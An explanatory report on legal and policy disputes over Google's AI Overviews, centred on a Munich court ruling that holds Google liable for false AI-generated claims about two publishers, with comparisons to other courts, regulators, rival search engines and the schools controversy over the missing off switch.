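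The answers had merged the publishers with unrelated companies. Both cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and mentioned neither publisher. Microsoft's Copilot had made a similar mistake about Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser and an escapee from a psychiatric institution, apparently because his name appeared on so many articles about crime.

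The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations. Google asked for further information on 24 February.

### Google's defence

Google argued that an AI Overview automatically displays other people's information, so the company should have the same protection as it does for ordinary search results. It said it therefore had to act only on obvious violations, and that the publishers' complaint had not shown one. It also pointed to customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders.

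The court disagreed, finding that the AI Overview had done more than list results. It had answered the query with a "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection to the other companies. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

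The reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI Overviews either. Google cannot easily establish whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it. People can also navigate the internet using links alone. The court accepted that many users might find AI Overviews convenient, but did not think convenience justified the protection given to something essential.

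At the hearing, Google argued that the links show readers where the information comes from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. It did not claim that the answer carried a visible warning. The court found nothing in the answer's text to indicate that it might be unreliable, although a menu beside it opened a box with information about the source. This finding does not match The Decoder's report that every AI-generated answer carries a warning.

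The court compared someone reading an AI Overview with someone who reads only a newspaper's front page. German courts already hold publishers liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article would correct it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link. Browsing data supports their assumption about readers, since very few people open the cited pages.

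The court also worried that the publishers would have no remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusations. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers could do nothing about a falsehood that took investigation to expose.

Google also argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court noted that the company had offered no evidence for this.

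### What the court ordered

The court issued an interim injunction, a fast provisional order that prohibits Google from repeating the statements. The order is not limited to Germany. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, and the company has to pay 80% of the court costs.

The main publisher had complained about ten statements and won on eight. It lost on the statement that it worked with a debt collection agency, because the court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publisher had not shown it to be false. It also lost on a statement about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, which appeared in neither AI Overview. Readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, but a court cannot forbid a company from publishing something that readers only infer.

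Google had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court treated some of the other statements as opinions, which German law protects more strongly, but these opinions rested on false facts. The court also gave them less weight because an algorithm had produced them and no person had formed the view they expressed. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* covers this part of the judgment in more detail.

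Google told Reuters in June that it would appeal. In *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, So (2026) reports that the company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google considers occasional misreadings of a page inherent in all search features. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* page lists the injunction as in force, and there has been no public sign of a decision on the appeal.

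### How other German courts have ruled

In October 2026 Forrester counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. One is clearly the court in Munich, and the other could be the one in Hamburg or Hamm, whose rulings Vetrugno describes.

| Court | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (regional) | 10 September 2025 | AI Overview on a medical topic, competition law | Claim failed, but liability possible in principle |
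| Hamburg (regional) | 23 September 2025 | False statement by a chatbot, personality rights | Personality rights apply to the chatbot's statement |
| Hamm (higher regional) | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition law | Operator has a comparable duty; further appeal allowed |
| Munich I (regional) | 28 May 2026 | AI Overview about two publishers, personality rights | Google directly liable |
| Berlin II (regional) | 1 June 2026 | AI Overview about perfumes, trademark law | Google not liable |

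A Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview because the overview was not false. But the judges wrote that an objectively incorrect overview, particularly on a medical subject, could amount to "an unreasonable obstruction" of a business, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*.

The Berlin court took a view closer to Google's. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and directed people to cheaper imitations, known as "scent twins". The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising. It said users would understand that the text summarized other websites and that Google does not sell perfume.

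Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, prefers the Berlin approach, which it considers closer to Europe's traditional distinction between publishers and intermediaries. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two decisions are compatible, and the facts support that reading. Every statement in the Berlin answers linked to a search result that backed it up, while the worst accusations in the Munich case had no source. The legal tests also differ, because a company can be the author of a sentence without using a trademark to sell anything.

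Under the Munich court's approach, Google could be liable even when an AI Overview faithfully summarises a false web page. Some of the accusations in the Munich case may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made even those its own by rewording them.

The Federal Court of Justice may settle the question in the Hamm case. The Munich case cannot reach that court in its present form, because interim cases in Germany end at the higher regional courts.

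### American defamation law and Section 230

Wolf River Electric, a solar power contractor in Minnesota, filed the best-known US lawsuit over an AI Overview in 2025. It alleges that Google's answer falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts after seeing such results, and it sought more than $100 million. At the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

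American law protects search companies more strongly than Germany's notice-and-take-down rule does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The service can usually keep that protection even after someone complains. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

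A company can argue that Section 230 covers its generative answers because their substance comes from other people's websites. That argument is reasonable when an answer closely paraphrases a page, but much weaker when the model has invented a lawsuit or attributed one company's record to another, because no other website provided the false statement. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the law might not protect AI-generated content, but the court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

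Even without the shield, an American claimant has to prove fault. Private individuals and businesses generally have to show at least negligence, and public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These standards are difficult to apply to a sentence that no employee read before it appeared. In Munich the publishers did not have to prove fault, because they wanted an order to stop rather than compensation.

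In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong and he had not believed the claim. It also found no negligence and no damage to Walters. The Munich judges thought that most readers have no reason to check an answer, but the reader in the Georgia case had checked. The Georgia court's reliance on the warning is less persuasive as a general rule, since studies suggest that people take little notice of such disclaimers.

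### What the regulators are examining

The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority are both examining AI Overviews, but mainly for their effect on publishers. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes both inquiries. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025 to determine whether Google uses publishers' content without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search results. In July 2026 PPC Land reported that the Commission was separately preparing a fine under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission's concerns in that case include whether Google uses AI Overviews to favour its own services.

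The UK authority proposed in January 2026 letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. It also proposed clearer attribution of sources and fairer, more transparent ranking. By June, Google was introducing the opt-out under a binding order, according to Tech Times.

Accuracy is not a main subject of either authority's work. Clearer attribution could help the few readers who open the sources, but letting publishers opt out could deprive the answers of good pages. Cohen and Davies object to the opt-out on competition grounds. They argue that the real harm is that Google keeps traffic that would otherwise go to publishers, and that an opt-out would not restore it.

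The Munich court held that the publishers' only option under the EU's AI Act was to complain to a regulator. Individuals such as Bernklau may have more options, because the EU's data protection law covers people but not companies.

### Who pays, and what that encourages

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes liability as one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. The economic reasoning is that a company has less reason to prevent a loss if someone else bears it:

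saving to the company = losses prevented × share of those losses it would have to pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an additional check costs a search company €2 million a year and prevents false statements that would have cost other people €5 million, so it is worthwhile overall. If the company had to compensate everyone in full, the check would save it €5 million, and it would run the check. If victims recovered only a fifth of their losses, the check would save the company €1 million, and it would have no financial reason to run it, apart from its reputation. The same reasoning applies to a slower launch or a larger model.

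Search companies probably pay for only a small share of the damage their false answers cause. A business may never find out about a false AI Overview, because the text changes from one search to the next and customers who believe it go elsewhere. Even the Munich publishers, who found the false answers and won their case, received no compensation in it, and any fine for a breach would go to the state.

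Defamation law also protects the people an answer describes, not the people who read it. A wrong drug dose or hunting season date damages nobody's reputation, so a reader who acts on one would need a different kind of claim. Schneier on Security cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. But the customer was buying a ticket from the company that ran the chatbot, so the case was simpler than a claim by a user of a free search engine would be.

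Greater liability also has drawbacks. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage companies to restrict answers too heavily. In Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Glyn Moody points out that no company can guarantee perfectly accurate AI answers. Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and still have a search engine, but a chatbot company would have little to offer without generated text and might leave the country.

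Making search companies pay for all the losses caused by false answers could lead them to withdraw answers that do more good than harm, because they earn only part of the value that correct answers create. Suppose a set of answers saved users €10 million worth of time, caused €3 million in losses and earned Google €1 million. The benefits would exceed the losses, but Google would withdraw the answers if it had to pay for all of the losses.

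When a search engine withdraws an AI answer, though, users still have the links, and people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were about as satisfied without AI Overviews as with them. Google also wouldn't have to withdraw every AI answer. The legal risk is greatest for queries that combine a name with an accusation, and the company already shows AI Overviews selectively.

Warnings can also be most useful for those queries, because someone who searches for a shop's name and "scam" may be about to lose money to a real scam. The Munich court expected Google to prove damaging claims and did not accept customer reviews as proof, so a cautious company might stop passing on accurate complaints about dishonest businesses. Such businesses could also use legal threats to get true statements removed. These effects of the ruling would be more serious than the loss of AI Overviews in general.

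The Munich court mentioned a possible compromise but did not have to decide on it. Google might have to check an answer only after someone complains, but it would then have to compare the answer with its sources even if the error was not obvious. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. Such a rule would require far less work than checking every answer in advance, and it would give companies little reason to withhold answers that nobody has challenged. But it would not address harm that occurs before a complaint, so it would put only limited pressure on companies to test more thoroughly before launch.

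An answer can be corrected without being removed. By the time of the hearing, searches for Verlagshaus24 and "scam" were producing a different AI Overview, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the revision to machine learning.

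## Was the speed justified, and what else could the companies have done?

The answer about Verlagshaus24 improved after Google published it, which is broadly how Google and Microsoft expected their products to improve. When Microsoft launched the new Bing, Nadella said that a race had begun and that his company would move fast. *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023) described the strategy as getting people to use generative AI straight away instead of waiting for engineers to fix hallucinations.

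Waiting for a complete fix for hallucinations could have meant waiting indefinitely. In May 2024 Pichai told The Verge's podcast Decoder that they were an "inherent feature" of language models and "still an unsolved problem". Critics mostly argue about who should see the mistakes, how many are acceptable, and whether people can refuse the product, and few demand a search engine that never makes any.

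### Testing on the public

Reid's main defence of AI Overviews was that no test can match millions of people making novel searches. Microsoft said much the same about Bing. The argument is sound for rare queries, but it supports a gradual release at least as well as a sudden one:

chance that a fault occurs at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one search in 10 million causes a fault, a test of 30 million searches has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Google handles nearly 14 billion searches a day, so a test on a random 1% of them would reach 30 million in about five hours.

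Testing also depends on someone noticing the faults. Google tested AI Overviews on some real traffic before the launch, so some bad answers may have appeared without anyone recognising them. After the launch, the public exposed bad answers for free by sharing screenshots. With a smaller release, Google would have had to pay more people to read answers, or reward users for reporting bad ones. It has not published how many answers its reviewers read or which faults they caught, so outsiders can't judge how much more a longer test would have found.

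Critics also object that AI Overviews gave people no choice about taking part, whereas the users of Bing's preview and most of those in Google's trial had signed up. Pichai himself had given a reason for caution in April 2023, when CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether society was ready for AI. He saw "a mismatch" between how fast the technology was moving and how fast institutions adapt, although he was encouraged that people had begun to worry so early, according to Fortune (2023). A month later he wrote in the *Financial Times* that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", according to PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades* (2023). The year-long trial was consistent with those statements, but enrolling hundreds of millions of people within about a week is harder to reconcile with them.

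### Would rivals have taken the users?

Pichai's account of ChatGPT's success suggests that a slower Google might have lost its users. NDTV reported that he compared ChatGPT with YouTube, which "came out of nowhere" while Google was working on its own video search, and with Instagram, which did the same to Facebook. He also said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "the window had shifted". He presumably meant that people would now accept an imperfect chatbot, even from Google.

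The early evidence doesn't support the strongest version of this argument. Microsoft moved first, but by 2025 no rival had taken market share from Google, despite Google's year-long trial. Meyer judged in October 2023 that Microsoft's aggression was paying off, but he based this on a 13% rise in its revenue and 29% growth in its cloud business, Azure, neither of which shows that Bing was winning searches.

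Google would therefore probably have kept its position if it had spent a few more months testing. A delay of several years could have weakened that position, because ChatGPT was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day by March 2025 and habits are hard to reverse. Google's public trial may also have reassured some users that they didn't need to leave.

The competitive argument can also be made on behalf of users, who may get worse answers from whichever product they switch to. Suppose 9% of people who read Google's generative answer end up misinformed, compared with 7% of those who use its links and 12% of those who ask a rival's chatbot. If a share m of them leave because Google delays, the delay reduces errors when:

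12% × m + 7% × (1 − m) < 9%

This holds as long as m is below 40%. But if 10% of people who used links ended up misinformed, any delay would increase errors, even if nobody left. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published how often people end up misinformed after using ordinary links on real searches.

Some of Google's critics think it was never under enough pressure to justify its speed. Platformer argued in 2024 that when Google slows down or temporarily reverses course, it does so for its own benefit, not for the websites that depend on it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, wrote in November 2026 that Google was "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Google will cut off search access for students*). If Khan is right about Google's power, the company could have waited without much risk. But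 waiting too long could have weakened that power, so Google could have been both dominant and under pressure.

### Mostly right, at enormous scale

AI Overviews answered 91% of Oumi's factual questions correctly by February 2026, up from 85% four months earlier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Google’s “Near-Accurate” AI Overviews Fuels Misinformation* reports that some researchers consider such systems "good enough", but argues against accepting them at this scale. Google's spokesperson told Ortiz that AI Overviews "clear the same high-quality bar" as its other search features.

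Bader replied that people should worry more about the scale than the accuracy rate. Reid had cited scale in Google's defence in her 2024 post, which said that with billions of queries a day, "there are bound to be some oddities and errors".

Scale alone can't settle the argument, because it multiplies correct answers as well as wrong ones. But it does make careful testing better value. For a company that shows a billion answers a day, a $10 million evaluation costs less than three-thousandths of a cent per answer over a year. Google couldn't reasonably say that such a test was unaffordable, though a small search engine could.

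As accuracy rose, the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%, a loss that critics consider just as important. The links became less useful to people who check them, but the higher accuracy probably matters more to those who only read the answer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cites one report in which only 8% of people consistently verified AI answers, and another in which users followed incorrect AI guidance nearly 80% of the time. By those figures, most readers benefited from the newer model, but the links did little to protect them from its remaining errors.

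Bader also objected that AI Overviews benefit from the trust Google earned with ordinary search. He said the errors carry "the visual authority of the world's most trusted search engine", and that putting an answer first implicitly tells people to believe it. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, said users are partly responsible. Companies already tell people to check the answers, he said, but many users assume their query is among the 90% that Google answers correctly.

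Toubia's point would be stronger if warnings changed behaviour, but studies suggest they seldom do. Bader's depends on AI Overviews being less reliable than the results people had learned to trust. Google says AI Overviews were as reliable as featured snippets in 2024, and if so, much of his objection no longer holds. According to PPC Land (2026), Pichai reluctantly acknowledged in a May 2026 interview that one of Google's search experiences was more opinionated than it should be.

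Google could resolve several of these disputes by publishing data it has or could easily collect. The most useful would be the error rate for a random sample of real queries, the error rate for featured snippets on the same queries, and the behaviour of a random group of users who saw no AI Overviews. When Decoder's host asked Pichai in 2024 whether Google would release data to support its claims about traffic to websites, Pichai called it a fair question. The Decoder's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai just gave the most evasive interview* listed the exchange among its examples of evasiveness. Bader thinks companies operating at this scale should have to fund independent audits. Sap pointed out that outside researchers have to test AI Overviews through the ordinary search page because Google offers them no controlled access.

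### What other search engines chose

Google's rivals had similar technology and made different decisions about who would see generative answers, and when.

| Company | Design choice | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Opened Bing's chatbot to selected people first, then limited the length of conversations | Reach, and long conversations |
| DuckDuckGo | Drew its first answers, in March 2023, almost entirely from Wikipedia | Questions that an encyclopaedia doesn't cover |
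| Brave | Turned on summaries by default in March 2023, with a setting to switch them off | Users who switch them off |
| Kagi | Lets users request an answer, for example by ending a query with a question mark | Everyone who doesn't ask |
| Baidu | Waited for Chinese regulators before opening its chatbot to the public in August 2023 | About five months |
| Naver | Began a separate trial in September 2023 and added AI summaries to ordinary results in March 2025 | About a year and a half |

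These choices show that slower and more limited launches were practical. It's unclear whether the answers were more accurate, because researchers have mostly tested Google's answers and the large chatbots. Some of the companies also risked less by holding back. Kagi charges a subscription and carries no adverts, so it has little reason to show AI answers to people who don't want them.

Baidu, China's largest search engine, shows the cost of expanding before the advertising is ready. During 2025 it put generative answers on many more of its results pages but had hardly begun to sell adverts around them. In the second quarter, its advertising revenue fell 15% from a year earlier. A weak economy and competition from other Chinese apps probably contributed to the fall as well.

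DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, now makes generative answers optional. It also runs a separate page that has no AI features and filters AI-made pictures out of image results by default. After Google announced more AI features in May 2026, daily visits to that page more than tripled by 28 May and averaged about 84% above normal from 19 May, according to DuckDuckGo figures reported by the Thai website Sanook (2026).

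The percentages show that some people want search without AI, but not how many, because they don't include the number of visits. *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, June 2026) described a Google AI Overview that directed people searching for phrases such as "no AI" to DuckDuckGo's page.

### The missing off switch

Google gives users less control over its AI search features than it gives website owners. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, found in October 2026 that users had only imperfect workarounds. By then, Google had begun rolling out an opt-out for website owners, according to Southern (2026) in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*.

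The lack of a switch caused a political dispute that autumn, when American schools tried to keep AI away from their pupils. In August, Google had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who used Google Classroom, its software for assignments. Until then it had limited Gemini to students aged 18 or over. Weeks later the country's two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's ban covered elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covered all pupils.

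On 3 November Google partly reversed its decision. It said that Gemini and its search engine would be "entirely off" for pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). But administrators could not turn on search without its AI features. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told the *New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", and that pupils in schools that banned AI would not have access to search.

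Google described the policy as "more choice, not less" and promised that AI Overviews and AI Mode would guide pupils through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers. Tangermann (2026) reported in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion". In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, Rogelberg (2026) quoted a critic of educational technology who could see a business reason for the policy but not an educational one.

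Some schools found they could remove the answers themselves. On 13 November, campaigners against screen time spoke at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee. By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from the district's devices, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). The district, which has half a million pupils, said it had suspended the feature temporarily to keep pupils' experiences "age-appropriate and safe".

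The district probably used a third-party filter, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026). Fairfax County, Virginia, built its own browser plug-in. TechSpot noted that such tools depend on how Google structures its results pages, so a redesign could break them.

Phillips's statement is true in the sense that Google's ordinary ranking has for years used AI models that would be hard to remove. But the schools were asking Google to leave out the text that a language model writes, which it already does for many queries. Its "Web" filter removes that text after a search, and Google ran its search engine in France without AI Overviews until 22 July 2026. *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026), which an academic wrote for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, agrees that disabling the answers was technically possible. Google's refusal therefore looks more like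 a product decision than a technical limit.

In November, hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking managers to let schools turn off AI features without losing search. They wrote that press coverage had made Google look as though it was punishing schools, and that many parents and teachers had real concerns.

Because of the policy, Google could lose some of the pupils it wants to keep. DuckDuckGo offered itself to schools within two days, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026). Jack Kelanic, chief information officer for the Los Angeles schools, told the board's committee that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, reported that at the start of December, opposition from districts and policymakers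 was still growing.

### What safer options would have cost

Making AI Overviews opt-in would have reduced their coverage the most, because most people never change a default setting. Google would also have received less feedback, and people who rarely try new features would have missed the benefits. But some people would still have used them. AI Mode, which people generally choose to open, had about two-fifths as many monthly users as AI Overviews in May 2026. Sap similarly suggested putting generative answers in a separate tab, though he thought this would be only "slightly" better.

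An off switch would have been much cheaper. Google testified that AI Overviews had increased queries by 1.5% to 2%. If a tenth of users switched them off and each searched 2% less as a result, total queries would fall by 0.2%. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews made no measurable difference to clicks on adverts or to people's satisfaction, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of revenue. Google would also save the computing needed to generate the hidden answers.

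For the same reason, a switch to turn off AI answers would prevent few errors, because it would mostly be used by people who already distrusted them. It would do more in schools, where one administrator can decide for thousands of children.

Google could also have excluded whole subjects. Of the 7,491 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 74 were in the health category, so leaving out health would have removed about 1% of that sample. The share is probably higher in ordinary use, because about half of the trending queries concerned sport. Patients would have lost good advice along with bad. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, 95% of the AI Overviews assessed for urgency referred people to care appropriately. Google could have kept those referrals and withheld advice on drug doses, but its software would have had to reliably distinguish the two kinds of question.

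Declining to answer when confidence is low also reduces coverage, but it spreads the loss across subjects. Google could have started with the stricter rules it adopted after the errors of May 2024 and relaxed them as the answers improved. This would have withheld some correct answers and probably slowed growth in the user numbers Google reported to investors.

A search engine can also express doubt in the answer itself. In an experiment that Sap described to Ortiz, participants saw trivia questions with only the beginning of an AI's response. When the opening words expressed certainty, nearly 90% of participants relied on the AI, but when they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. That effect is far larger than researchers have found for general disclaimers, and the search engine doesn't have to answer fewer questions to get it. But it is hard to express doubt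 only where it's needed. Models often sound sure when they are wrong, partly because their training rewards confident answers. If a model hedged every answer, people would learn to ignore the hedging.

Fuller retrieval would have taken more computing and time, but Google could have limited it to risky questions. If 5% of queries needed five times as much computing as the rest, total computing would rise by 20% (0.95 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2), and most users would wait no longer than before. People asking about a drug dose would probably tolerate a few extra seconds. Google says it requires more reliable sources for questions about health and money, so it can recognise at least some risky questions. It has not published how many errors the additional searches would remove.
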